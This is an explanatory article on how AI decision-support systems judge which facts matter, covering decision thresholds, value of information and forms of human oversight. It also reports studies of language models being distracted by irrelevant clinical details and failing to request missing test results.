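# Contextual relevance judgement in AI decision support, and human oversight of it

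## What relevance, consequence and oversight mean in a decision

In decision support, a computer system gives a person a score, an alert or a recommendation, and the person makes the decision. Hospitals use it to identify patients who may be deteriorating, child protection agencies to rank reports of neglect, courts to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and armed forces to nominate targets. Some systems are formulas with a short, fixed list of inputs. Others are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and turn a written account of a case into written advice.

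Contextual relevance judgement is the ability to tell which facts about the case at hand bear on the decision. It has to be considered alongside how much harm each kind of mistake would do and whether the person who receives the output can catch it when it is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, which researchers have studied most. A finding from a hospital does not automatically apply to a courtroom or a battlefield, where errors harm different people and there may be nobody to ask for a missing fact. But the basic vocabulary is the same everywhere, and much of it comes from decision analysis, which statisticians and engineers developed in the 1950s and 1960s and physicians adopted in the 1970s.

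### Consequence and the decision threshold

An invented patient has a headache. From what she has said so far, her chance of a bleed in or around the brain is 0.5%, or one in 200. A triage service, which sorts patients by urgency, can send her home or send her for a scan. In this example, a missed bleed counts as 99 units of harm, a needless scan counts as 1 (for the radiation, the wait, and the scanner time another patient could have used), and the right choice counts as 0. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic short, but the situation is familiar. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar patient and treats a missed bleed as orders of magnitude worse than an unnecessary scan. It is an opinion article, and its lead author is affiliated with a company, Atman Labs, as well as with Oxford University Hospitals.

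The expected loss of a choice is its average loss over many patients like this one. Sending them all home has an expected loss of 0.005 × 99 = 0.495, and scanning them all has an expected loss of 0.995 × 1 = 0.995. So sending her home is the better choice on present information, even though one in 200 such patients goes home with a bleed.

The balance tips as the chance of a bleed rises. If *p* is that chance, sending the patient home costs *p* × (cost of a miss) and scanning her costs (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the decision threshold, the probability of danger above which acting is better than waiting:

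decision threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Here the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If the two errors were equally bad, it would be 50%. A system that acts on whichever possibility is more likely treats the errors as equally bad, and it would send home a patient with a 40% chance of a bleed.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter published by the National Academies, credits this formula to a 1975 paper by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. The chapter also gives the example of patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung who are allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. Many physicians say they would start blood thinners for such a patient at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot. Under the formula, that threshold implies that these physicians treat a missed clot as 9 to 19 times as bad as needless treatment.

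The arithmetic does not determine how bad each error is, so whoever sets the threshold has to judge that by expressing every risk and benefit in one unit, whether dollars, years of life or the patient's own preferences. The chapter describes this as difficult. In medicine, the same patient usually bears most of the harm from either error. In a bail decision, a false alarm keeps the defendant in jail, while a miss may harm somebody else, so the ratio between the two harms becomes a question of justice between people.

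### Relevance and the value of information

A fact is relevant to a decision if learning it could change which option is best. Suppose that before choosing, a nurse can ask the headache patient only whether the pain peaked within seconds. In the invented example, 90% of patients with a bleed would answer yes, and so would 10% of the others. Among 10,000 such patients, the answers divide as follows.

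| Answer | Patients with a bleed | Patients without | Chance of a bleed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 45 | 995 | 4.3% | Scan |
| No | 5 | 8,955 | 0.06% | Send home |

The service now scans everyone who answers yes and sends the rest home. This results in 995 needless scans and 5 missed bleeds, a total loss of 995 + (5 × 99) = 1,490 units, or about 0.149 per patient. Without the question, the loss was 0.495 per patient. The difference, about 0.35, is the question's value of information, which is the expected reduction in loss from learning a fact before deciding. A perfect test that added no loss of its own would save the whole 0.495, so one question that takes a few seconds achieves about 70% of the largest possible reduction.

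A question has no value if even its most worrying answer would raise the chance of a bleed only to 0.75%. The patient goes home whatever she says, and the expected loss stays at 0.495, although the nurse would know a little more about her. Sheridan (1995), in *Reflections on information and information value*, makes the same distinction between two meanings of "information". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, treated it as a reduction in uncertainty, while the engineer Ronald Howard, writing in 1966, defined its value as the difference between what one can gain by acting with the knowledge and without it. The idea of information value is somewhat older than Howard's paper. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a 1959 work by Robert Schlaifer for the monetary version.

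Physicians face worthless questions of this kind in practice. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a patient with typical angina (chest pain brought on by exertion) has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at well under 76%, so neither result would change their decision to treat.

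Relevance in this sense depends on the costs as well as on the facts. If a missed bleed cost only 9 units, the threshold would be 10%. A "yes" about the onset of the pain would leave the patient at 4.3%, below the threshold, so the question would be worthless. Relevance also depends on the patient's starting probability. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two probability limits for a diagnostic test. The physician should withhold treatment without testing below the lower limit, treat without testing above the upper limit, and test only between them. With the original costs and no cost for asking, the limits for the onset question are about 0.11% and 8.3%.

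However, valuing questions one at a time can mislead. For example, two independent questions could each raise the chance of a bleed from 0.5% to 0.75%. Neither is worth anything alone, but two worrying answers would raise the chance to about 1.1%, past the threshold. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a formal result of this kind, that always choosing the most informative next question can fall short of the best strategy when no question is decisive on its own.

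### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

The onset question is a crude detector of bleeds, so its sensitivity and specificity can be measured. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a test or system flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, also 90% here. The chance that a flagged patient is in danger is a separate figure. It is only 4.3% in the example, because harmless headaches are so much more common than bleeds that a tenth of them far outnumber nine-tenths of the bleeds. About 96 of every 100 alarms are therefore false, but scanning is still right at these costs.

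Sensitivity and specificity both vary with the people researchers choose to study. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists 13 studies of CT scans for detecting the spread of lung cancer within the chest, with sensitivities from 29% to 95%. A study that includes only the sickest patients will overstate sensitivity, and one that uses healthy volunteers for comparison will overstate specificity.

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the cutoff above which the score triggers an alarm. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) showed that decision theory can guide this choice, and that the best cutoff differs between someone concerned with health and someone concerned with money. A lower cutoff catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic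 (ROC) curve, which engineers first used to describe how well radar distinguished warplanes from other objects. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

AUROC does not reflect how much harm each kind of error does, and it does not set a cutoff. The best cutoff is where the slope of the ROC curve equals (1 − *p*)/*p* multiplied by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, where *p* is how common the danger is. For the headache patients, that slope is about 2, so lowering the cutoff is worthwhile as long as flagging another 1% of the patients without a bleed also catches at least another 2% of those with one.

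AUROC also doesn't show whether the scores are accurate as probabilities, because it depends only on their order. Dividing every probability a system produces by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a patient scored at 4% is now scored at 0.4% and sent home.

### Why relevance is hard to specify in advance

The value of a question is easy to calculate once somebody has thought of the question, but it is difficult to know what to consider in the first place. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces the name to a narrower puzzle that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969, which was how to describe in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. Logicians have more or less solved that puzzle. The wider problem is how any reasoner can consider only what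 is relevant without first examining everything that is not. Relevance depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant result is a cup ready to fill if the robot is making tea, but a bare patch of shelf if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could write rules for which facts count in which context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context from features that somebody had selected as relevant, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this led to an endless regress. Jerry Fodor argued that no boundary between relevant and irrelevant facts exists in advance, because anything could turn out to be relevant. Some philosophers doubt that these difficulties are all one problem, and Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophical objections only superficially related to one another.

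The designers of a score with fixed inputs decide once, at the design stage, which facts are relevant. One well-known rule estimates the chance of a heart complication during surgery. Its designers identified the findings that best predicted complications and gave each a numerical weight. The clinician adds up the weights that apply to the patient and looks at how often earlier patients with similar totals had complications. A fact outside the list cannot change the total, however alarming it is. A distractor, which is a detail added to a case that should not change the answer, therefore has no effect on the score unless it is an input. The clinician alone must account for any unusual fact that is not an input but should change the answer.

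By contrast, when a language model reads free text, any detail in the text can influence the output, including details that no designer foresaw and details that should have no influence. Nobody has specified which facts count, and any fact that the patient never mentioned is missing from the text.

Some evidence suggests that language models can help select the considerations relevant to a question, a step that fixed models leave out. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a language model proposes relevant background considerations and writes a small probability model containing them. The system then uses ordinary statistical inference to answer the question. They count the selection as successful if reasoning from the chosen subset gives nearly the same answer as reasoning from everything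 the reasoner knows. They tested the system on stories about sporting events, and in one experiment they added observations that members of the public had written specifically to change a prediction. The system matched human judgements better than a language model alone. However, the tests measured agreement with people, and they used stories about sports such as tug-of-war and canoe racing, in which overlooking a consideration harms nobody.

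### Four abilities

A system can handle one aspect of relevance well and another badly, and a single accuracy figure does not show the difference. The example of the headache patient shows how four separate abilities can fail.

Ignoring irrelevant details is the easiest part to test. Suppose the patient adds that she is calling from her sister's house. This does not change the chance of a bleed or the harm from missing one, so the advice should stay the same. A tester can check this by running the case with and without that detail.

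Asking for what is missing means seeking relevant facts that the model has not been given. In an illustration by Sivanathan and colleagues, a 41-year-old woman does not volunteer that her pain peaked within seconds, and the model never asks. Most medical tests of language models cannot detect this failure because they supply a complete history, although some researchers now build tests with incomplete ones. Asking more questions does not always help. The same article cites one study in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%, but another, with 13,917 participants, in which a systematic interview about symptoms did better than letting users guide the exchange.

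Even with all the facts, a system still has to weigh how harmful each possible error would be. It might correctly put the chance of a bleed at 4.3% but send the patient home because a tension headache is far more likely. Its threshold for acting is too high. In medicine the result is under-triage, which means assigning a patient to less urgent care than the reference standard requires. Scanning everybody would not solve the problem, because in the example the expected loss is 0.995 per patient, twice that of sending everybody home.

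The last ability is turning a recognised danger into the right advice. When prompted, the model in the illustration by Sivanathan and colleagues lists subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain, among the possible causes. It then advises against the test that could confirm one and assigns the patient to routine follow-up. Experiments in a very different setting suggest that such gaps between recognition and action are real. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models move through simple grid worlds described in text, and used the models' reports and internal activity to estimate what they represented about their situation. The models often represented information that mattered to the task more reliably than they acted on it. The researchers caution that their measurements alone do not identify the cause of each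 failure, and results from grid worlds are little guide to how often a medical system would behave this way. A system that recognises a danger but doesn't act on it can give the same advice as one with a badly placed threshold, and the patient goes home in both cases. Telling these failures apart requires evidence of what the system had registered before it gave its advice.

### Three forms of oversight

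Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person, the overseer, can notice that a system's output is wrong and prevent its effect. An override is a decision by the overseer that departs from the system's recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate, with named people assigned to it, and that it is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Union's AI Act legally requires oversight of high-risk systems.

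In the closest form of oversight, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. If the system recommends sending the headache patient home, a nurse must agree before the patient leaves. In its ethics guidelines, a European Commission expert group calls this "human-in-the-loop". The law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, notes that in many cases this approach is not possible or not necessarily desirable.

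Monitoring and stepping in gives the system more autonomy. The system advises patients directly, while a clinician watches many consultations and halts or corrects the ones that look wrong. The guidelines' nearest term is "human-on-the-loop". The clinician has to pick out the cases that need attention. Gaube and colleagues treat this task as signal detection, in which overseers have their own sensitivity and specificity. The clinician also has to watch passively for long stretches, and people are bad at staying vigilant when they do that.

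An overseer can also work on many cases at once, by setting rules and auditing results. For example, a hospital decides which patients the system may be used for and sets the cutoff. Its staff then check last month's records for patients with bleeds who were sent home on the system's advice. The audit may reveal a slow decline in performance that nobody could notice from single cases, though too late to help the patients in those records. Gaube and colleagues divide this work between people who retrain or redesign the system and compliance officers who enforce regulations and contracts. They expect effective oversight to combine such work with oversight in real time.

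Putting a person in any of these roles achieves little unless the person can do the job. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority and skill to intervene, and enough time left for an intervention to be feasible. A nurse who sees only a summary of the headache consultation may have no way to learn that nobody asked about the onset. An overseer who is responsible for harm but lacks the means to prevent it provides what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

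Even an overseer who has the information and the authority may not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or lack of output, when other evidence available to the person contradicts it. For example, a nurse hears a patient say that the pain came on in an instant, but books a routine follow-up because the screen recommends one. Or a doctor takes a grey, sweating patient less seriously because a monitor has raised no alarm. The definition requires contradicting evidence because a nurse with no sign that the advice was bad had no chance to catch the error, and following good advice is not an error. To measure automation bias, a researcher therefore has to know what else the overseer could see, and preferably what she would have decided without the system, because agreement with the system is not enough to show bias.

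## Irrelevant details in medical questions and records

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) found that adding an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic word problems sharply reduced language models' accuracy. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped, and later researchers tried similar instructions in medicine.

### Targeted distractors in exam questions

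In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) built a medical benchmark called MedQA-TD ("MedQA with Targeted Distractors"). It uses 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each describing a patient in about seven sentences and offering four answers. The researchers added to each case a sentence that leaves the right answer unchanged but suggests a particular wrong one. Like most medical benchmarks, MedQA-TD does not test whether a model asks for missing information.

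In one question, the right answer is "smudge cells", burst white blood cells typical of a form of leukaemia. A wrong option is "teardrop cells", misshapen red blood cells that suggest scarring of the bone marrow. The added sentence is "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers." Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, chose smudge cells without this sentence and teardrop cells with it. A parrot's feathers could not change which answer is best, so the sentence has no value of information.

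A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the distractors. Some attribute a medical detail to somebody other than the patient, and others use a medical term in a joke or metaphor. For each kind, the model wrote eight candidates per wrong answer and discarded any that also pointed to the right one. It then answered the question with each remaining candidate in place, and the researchers kept the sentence that pushed it furthest towards a wrong answer. Two doctoral students in epidemiology independently reviewed 100 of the finished questions, and neither thought any added sentence changed the right answer.

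The researchers tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can run and inspect because their parameters are public. Each kind of distractor lowered every model's accuracy by 19 to 32 percentage points. The table gives averages over both kinds for six of the models, and their results on MedDistractQA, an earlier test with the same two kinds of distractor. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original questions | MedDistractQA | MedQA-TD |
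|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.7% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answers | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical, reasoning) | 74.6% | 65.5% | 55.1% |

Medical training did not protect the models, and written reasoning only partly helped. The alterations also shifted errors toward the targeted wrong answer, which MedGemma-27B chose for about 12% of the original questions and 38% of the altered ones.

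These losses are close to a worst case, because the researchers selected each sentence for the damage it did. In the two models they examined closely, choosing the most damaging wrong answer to target and then the most damaging wording each lowered scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points compared with a random choice. They also put the distractor at the end of the case, where it does the most harm. The nine models scored 4 to 10 points higher when it came at the beginning or in the middle. Correct answers were easiest to overturn when they had only a narrow lead over the targeted answer. In the two models, the distractor flipped 57 to 78% of the quarter with the narrowest lead, but only 10 to 25% of the quarter with the widest. MedQA-TD therefore measures how far a well-chosen irrelevant sentence can mislead a model, not how often an ordinary patient's small talk would.

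### Calling a detail irrelevant and using it anyway

When Hong and colleagues had the Llama model reason in writing about the parrot question, it wrote that the parrot was a red herring, but then used the feathers as a clue and chose teardrop cells. This is a single published example, and they did not count how often it happens. It suggests why defences that ask a model to identify irrelevant material might fail. They also measured how well three such defences work.

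The simplest defence is an instruction telling the model that it may ignore irrelevant conditions. It lowered accuracy on MedQA-TD in all three models tested, by at most half a percentage point. A more elaborate defence, called I³C, first asks the model whether each sentence is relevant, then adds its answers to the prompt and tells it to ignore whatever it judged irrelevant. Compared with ordinary written reasoning, I³C lowered accuracy from 44.2% to 39.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 47.7% to 47.0% in the Llama model. Accuracy also fell from 48.5% to 43.0% in the third model, the medically trained Llama-3-Meerkat-8B, but that model seldom gave its answers in the requested form, so its result is weak evidence about the method.

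A language model produces its answer from all the text in front of it. Telling the model to ignore a sentence doesn't remove that sentence from the text, and neither does a verdict that the sentence is irrelevant. The parrot can therefore still influence the answer, even when the verdict is correct. This matters for human oversight because a doctor who read the model's reasoning would see it dismiss the parrot and might assume that the parrot had played no part in the answer.

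Rewriting the case works better, provided that the rewrite leaves out the distractor. In System 2 Attention, the model extracts the useful part of the text and then answers from that extract alone. This raised the Llama model's accuracy from 40.7% to 55.7%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 33.7% to 36.5%, because most of Qwen's rewrites still contained the distractor. When a rewrite kept the distractor, the method improved accuracy by less than one point. Phi-4 removed it in roughly nine cases out of ten, and its accuracy rose by about 16 points. A model's own judgement of relevance can therefore be useful if the sentence it rejects is removed from the text it answers from.

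### Blocking the distracting sentence

The researchers' fix, EXCISE, works inside the model. As a language model processes text, it updates its representation of each word by drawing on earlier words in varying proportions. This mechanism is called attention, and it runs in many parallel units called heads. EXCISE can block a sentence without removing it from the text, by preventing all later words, including the answer, from drawing on it.

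An earlier approach switched off the attention heads that seemed responsible for distraction. Across four models, this raised average accuracy on MedQA-TD from 40.8% to 58.8%. Hong and colleagues then tested it with added sentences that pointed to the *right* answer, and accuracy fell from 78.5% to 32.9% because the models had started to avoid whatever option the sentence suggested. Blocking the added sentence itself gave about 65% in both conditions, close to the models' accuracy on the original questions, as one would expect if the sentence had no effect.

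That experiment relied on knowing which sentence was the distractor. To find it, EXCISE first reads the model's scores for the possible answers and notes how far the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up. It then blocks each sentence of the case in turn and measures the lead between the same two answers again:

influence of a sentence = lead before blocking − lead after blocking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that teardrop cells lead smudge cells by 2 points. Blocking the sentence that gives the patient's age reduces the lead to 1.8, so that sentence has an influence of 0.2. Blocking the sentence about the parrot puts smudge cells ahead by 1, so that sentence has an influence of 3. EXCISE selects the sentence with the greatest influence.

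However, the most influential sentence in an ordinary case is often a key clinical finding. Blocking it every time would cost about 8 to 10 points on the original questions. EXCISE therefore checks whether the selected sentence fits the rest of the case. It runs the model on that sentence alone and on the remaining sentences alone, and compares the hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. Before the comparison, it removes a component that nearly all sentences share and that would otherwise make them look alike. The result is a similarity score, which it sets against the scores of the other sentences:

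misfit = (average similarity of the other sentences − similarity of this one) / standard deviation of the others

EXCISE blocks the sentence only if its misfit exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose on separate questions. For the Llama model and Qwen3-8B, the threshold is one standard deviation. The check works because distractors tend to stand out in the models' internal activity, even when they change the answer. Where a distractor had turned a right answer into a wrong one, it was the worst-fitting sentence in 78 to 93% of cases. In the original questions, the most influential sentence was the worst-fitting only 12 to 13% of the time, slightly less than chance.

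| Model | Original questions, without EXCISE | Original questions, with EXCISE | MedQA-TD, without EXCISE | MedQA-TD, with EXCISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 61.7% | 33.7% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.7% | 59.6% | 40.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 63.0% | 61.5% | 37.7% | 59.2% |

EXCISE recovers roughly 76 to 85% of the accuracy lost to distractors, but the models lose 1.5 to 2.1 points on questions without a distractor. If all errors are equally bad, these figures imply that EXCISE is worth using once about 7 to 11% of cases contain a distractor as strong as those in MedQA-TD. On MedDistractQA the gains were only 5.0 to 10.7 points, so the threshold rises to between 13 and 30%.

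The method also needs about 25 runs of the model per question, which takes 0.7 to 0.8 seconds instead of 0.04. That delay would rarely matter in a clinic. A greater obstacle is that EXCISE requires access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital using a closed commercial model over the internet does not have. It also works only on multiple-choice questions with at least three sentences of case description. Hong and colleagues state that nobody should use it for patient care without clinical evaluation.

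Additional irrelevant remarks make the original distractor harder for EXCISE to find. The researchers added up to three, none of which pointed to an answer. Among the questions that the models got wrong after this change, EXCISE blocked the original distractor in 54 to 80% of cases with one extra remark, and in 35 to 64% with three. It also had more trouble with distractors about other people's health than with jokes and metaphors, possibly because a relative's illness resembles the patient's case. This weakness is hard to remove because family history is sometimes relevant. EXCISE is also not meant to correct false claims, and it would probably do little about a relative who plays down the patient's symptoms.

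The most serious difficulty is that a detail can be relevant without fitting the rest of the case. Exam writers choose findings that point towards one diagnosis, so an odd sentence is usually a distractor, but in a real patient the odd finding may be the one that matters. For example, a headache that peaked within seconds fits poorly with an otherwise ordinary account of stress and tiredness, yet it is the reason to order a scan. EXCISE blocked a sentence in 19 to 30% of the original questions, where every sentence belonged to the case. In the Llama model, this corrected 4.7% of the wrong answers and made 6.4% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so these figures don't show whether any of the new errors would have meant sending home a patient with a dangerous condition.

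### Unrelated history and stronger models

All nine models in the MedQA-TD tests were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that read both images and text, including two much stronger ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were hard to distract. The test used 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half abnormal. The models received each X-ray with its written report and had to decide whether the chest was abnormal.

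The researchers then inserted up to five older reports, which GPT-5 had written for the experiment. Four were about the brain, abdomen, wrist and knee. The fifth was about an earlier chest X-ray, which a doctor might consider relevant. The older reports were all normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal. With all five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85.

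Weaker models did worse. LLaVA 1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and MedGemma 1.5 from 0.85 to 0.71. Of the answers that were correct without the history, adding it made less than 3% wrong for GPT-5 and about 1% for Gemini, but as many as 18% for LLaVA, 19% for MedGemma 1.5 and 21% for Janus-Pro, another small model.

All eight models faced the same kinds of added report, so the gap between them reflects a difference between the models. Model size does not fully explain that gap, although the results could be read as showing that scale removes the problem. MedGemma and MedGemma 1.5 both have 4 billion parameters, yet the older version lost 4 points and the newer one lost 14. In the MedQA-TD tests, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma lost about as much accuracy as the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

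The distractors in the X-ray study were probably also less misleading. A normal knee report does not suggest a particular wrong answer about the chest as strongly as teardrop-shaped feathers suggest teardrop cells, and the researchers did not choose reports because they caused errors. The answer was also usually clear from the current report. In a separate experiment without added history, GPT-5 scored 0.83 from that report alone, as high as with the report and the X-ray together. MedQA-TD caused errors mostly on questions where a model was already uncertain, and the X-ray study may have had fewer such questions.

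The models in the same experiment depended heavily on that report. When Restrepo and colleagues replaced it with the report of a patient who had the opposite result, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.83 to 0.17. A report that the reader believes to be the patient's own is highly relevant, so a wrong chest report is not a distractor. Following it was not unreasonable either, since GPT-5 scored only 0.67 from the X-ray alone. But the models' stability with unrelated history was measured under favourable conditions, with a correct report always present. Telling the models to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference.

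The two studies are therefore compatible. Stronger models seem able to ignore unrelated records when the current record makes the answer clear. Neither study shows whether a sentence chosen to mislead these models would change their answers on a close question. Hong and colleagues tested no closed models, and they used the distractors that worked best against GPT-OSS-120B. A fair test of a stronger model would use new distractors chosen for how well they mislead that model.

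### Overlooking a small but important change

A model can also make the opposite error and treat an important fact as irrelevant. Exam questions are poorly suited to detecting this error because they describe a patient at one moment. *CLINICALMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 7,079 hospital cases in Chinese and English that follow each patient from admission to discharge. At each stage, the model receives new symptoms and results and must reassess the patient and adjust the treatment.

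The researchers examined 200 of the models' errors by hand and sorted them into five types: failure to detect subtle but critical changes, such as a slight shift in a laboratory result; unnecessary tests and treatments; wrong diagnoses; reasoning that does not match the patient's condition; and other errors. Because they looked only at errors, the classification cannot show how often a model misses a critical change.

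In one of the researchers' examples, a nine-year-old boy has a fever and pain on one side of his neck, and the first diagnosis is tonsillitis with inflamed lymph nodes. His C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, is 11.43 mg/L. At the next stage it is 46.76 mg/L, and he has red eyes, cracked lips and a rash. The model, DeepSeek-V3, recommended medicine for the fever and care for his eyes and skin. The researchers corrected this to immunoglobulin and aspirin, the usual treatment for Kawasaki disease, which can damage the arteries of the heart. The example suggests that models can also miss fairly conspicuous changes, in this case a fourfold rise in C-reactive protein alongside several new symptoms.

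Long records may make this worse. As a hospital stay went on, most of the models became less accurate at recommending tests and treatment, although they became better at assessing the patient's condition. Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated tests and treatments that clutter the record, but they did not test this by removing the repetition. Removing it safely would be difficult. For example, the boy's second C-reactive protein result comes from a repeated test, and a filter that discarded it as redundant would hide the change that should have altered his treatment.

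## The OncoRounds test: asking for missing information

In the tests described so far, the models received the facts about the patient without having to ask. A doctor who meets a new patient starts with much less and has to decide what to find out. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in 32 language models from 12 developers. Their test, OncoRounds, uses 20 invented patients with blood cancers or closely related diseases.

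### How a case unfolds

Krischan Braitsch, a haematologist (a specialist in blood diseases), wrote the cases from scratch so that no model could have been trained on them. Seven other specialists commented on them. The cases are deliberately hard. Typically, the disease has come back, resisted treatment or appeared after a transplant.

Each case has three rounds. In the first, the patient comes to a clinic or emergency department, and the model can request a physical examination, blood counts and simple scans. In the second, the patient is in hospital, and biopsies and more detailed imaging become available. The third adds genetic results and a detailed history of earlier treatment. On each turn, the model either requests one item or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan. The researchers allowed only one request per turn so that the model would have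 to request the most useful item first.

Five copies of GPT-5 Mini, a small model from OpenAI, then compare the answers with the reference answers and vote to give each element full, half or no marks. The model under test receives these marks before the next round. Its overall score is the average of its scores for diagnosis, alternatives and treatment.

One of the hardest cases, judging by the models' average score of 47.5%, is that of a 32-year-old woman with large masses in her neck and chest that threaten her airway. She has had Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, before, and the reference answer for the first round is that it has returned. The biopsy shows large abnormal B cells, a type of white blood cell, which points to a different lymphoma. The treatment now depends on whether two genes, MYC and BCL2, are rearranged in the cancer cells. If both are, the standard drug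 combination, R-CHOP, is inadequate and she needs a more intensive one.

MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model, obtained the genetic result in the second round, diagnosed the more aggressive lymphoma and recommended the intensive treatment. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, still lacked the result in the last round. It wrote that it needed to request the test and that a positive result would call for intensive treatment, so the test had a high value of information. But it did not make the request. Instead, it wrote, "Since we don't have that, we can assume it's classic DLBCL not double hit," and recommended R-CHOP. (DLBCL is the more common lymphoma, and "double hit" means that both genes are rearranged.)

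### Scores and requests

Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, scored highest overall, at 68.1%. The average was 56.3%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest model in the test, came last with 40.2%. On average, the models did better at naming the disease (66.6%) than at planning treatment (58.8%) or listing other plausible diagnoses (43.6%). The table shows how their results changed over the three rounds.

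| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Diagnosis fully correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partly correct | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| Overall score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

Models that obtained more of the available data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge.

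The correlation is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it, because the researchers did not control how much each model asked. A stronger model might both ask better questions and interpret the results better, in which case data and scores would rise together even if the extra data did little by itself. More requests did not always bring a higher score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.3 requests per round and scored 64.8%, while GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, averaged 5.6 and scored 50.3%. The study did not include a direct test, which would give a model the complete file in some runs and make it ask for information in others. If the model did much better with the complete file, missing information would be the cause.

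The share of available data that a model requests is also a crude measure of how well it asks, because every item counts equally, whether or not the result could change the decision. For the woman with lymphoma, the genetic test that determines her treatment counts no more than a routine scan. A model that requested every item on file would score 100%, but a doctor who did so would put patients through needless biopsies. OncoRounds does not penalize needless tests, although the program ends a case after too many invalid requests.

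Some of the gap also reflects how well a model handles the program. Only 58.8% of requests produced a result, while 17.2% were invalid, 15.2% were for items that were not yet available, and 8.8% led the program to suggest a similar item. In the first round of one case, GLM 5 took 12 turns, many of them to request protein tests and a bone marrow biopsy that were not available until later.

### The wording of the final round

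The fall to 26% in the last round may be due to the prompt's wording rather than poor judgement. The prompt described this round as final and instructed the model to provide a definitive diagnosis and treatment plan. Models could still request information, but some treated the wording as an instruction to stop asking.

In the case of a 71-year-old man with leukaemia, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote that a chromosome analysis was critical for judging his risk, but decided to answer without it because this was the final round. Its diagnosis received half marks, partly because it lacked the chromosome abnormalities that the analysis would have shown. In another leukaemia case, a summary of the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro describes the option to request more data as a possible trap. The model decided that it had to answer and treated a mutation in the gene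 FLT3 as confirmed, although no result had shown one. It based its treatment plan on a drug for that mutation, but the patient's mutation was in a different gene, TP53.

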